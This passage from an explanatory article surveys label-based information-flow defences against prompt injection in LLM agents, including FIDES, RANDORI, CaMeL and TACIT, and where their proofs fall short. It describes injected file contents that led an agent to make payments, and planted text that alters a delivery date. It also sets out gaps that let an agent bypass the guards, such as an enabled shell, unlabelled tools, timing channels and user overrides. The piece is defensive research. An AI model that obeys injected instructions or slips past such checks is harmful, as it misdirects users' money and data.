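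Another method limits how much untrusted data can influence a decision. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no, which gives an attacker control of one bit. A choice among n options gives at most log₂ n bits. The bits add up over repeated questions, and even one bit can be too many if it determines whether the agent makes a payment. The published FIDES tests did not use this feature.

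LLMbda lets a program relabel data explicitly, so a reviewer can find each place where it happens. A second theorem shows that marking untrusted data as trusted cannot release a secret, because the label records trust and secrecy independently. RANDORI's planning model decides what to relabel before it has read anything untrusted. When the researchers removed its ability to relabel, completed runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 of 48 to 30. Relabelling also explains both successful attacks, in which the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues think no defence based on labels can prevent this kind of attack, because the user delegated the decision to the file.

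*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking each part of a tool call separately. For example, the path of the file to repair may come from an error log, once trusted code has validated the path, but the log's contents may not determine which tool is used or whether the change is marked as approved. In 400 coding runs, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks.

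Labels also have to outlast a session if the agent has memory. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on stored data from one request to the next without showing the data to the planning model. In its tests, strong enforcement reduced how much work got done.

### What the proofs leave out

The FIDES tests had unusually good labels because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Deployers cannot do this for attacks that have not happened yet. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents. In that version, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. GitHub's MCP server labels files in private repositories as trusted, even though an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into them.

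The policy can also be wrong. A proof shows that the software enforces its rules, so if a rule mistakenly lets the assistant send the contract to a large mailing list, the software will allow it.

Every action also has to pass through the check. The guard in the MCPHunt pilot failed partly because it did not monitor every source. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has experimental label checks, but they cover only some tools. TACIT cannot inspect external programs that the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as well. Leaving an ordinary shell enabled would let the agent bypass both TACIT and PORTICO.

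The enforcing software must also be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. RANDORI is better protected against such errors because its proofs apply to the program that actually runs it, except for the part that contacts the model over the network. Researchers have machine-checked proofs of Scala's basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT's restricted version still needs its own proof.

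User approval can override these guarantees. Microsoft's version of FIDES can prompt the user to approve a blocked call, and approving it releases the data. Labels can at least make such prompts rarer and more informative, for example by showing who would gain access.

None of these proofs covers timing, one of the covert channels that worried Lampson. Odersky and colleagues note that a pure function could take longer for some secrets than for others. A proof about one system also doesn't automatically cover two connected systems, as McCullough showed for noninterference.

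An answer can also be wrong without breaking any rule, for example when planted text changes the delivery date. A policy requiring the message's text to come only from trusted sources would prevent this, but then the assistant couldn't report anything from the supplier's website.
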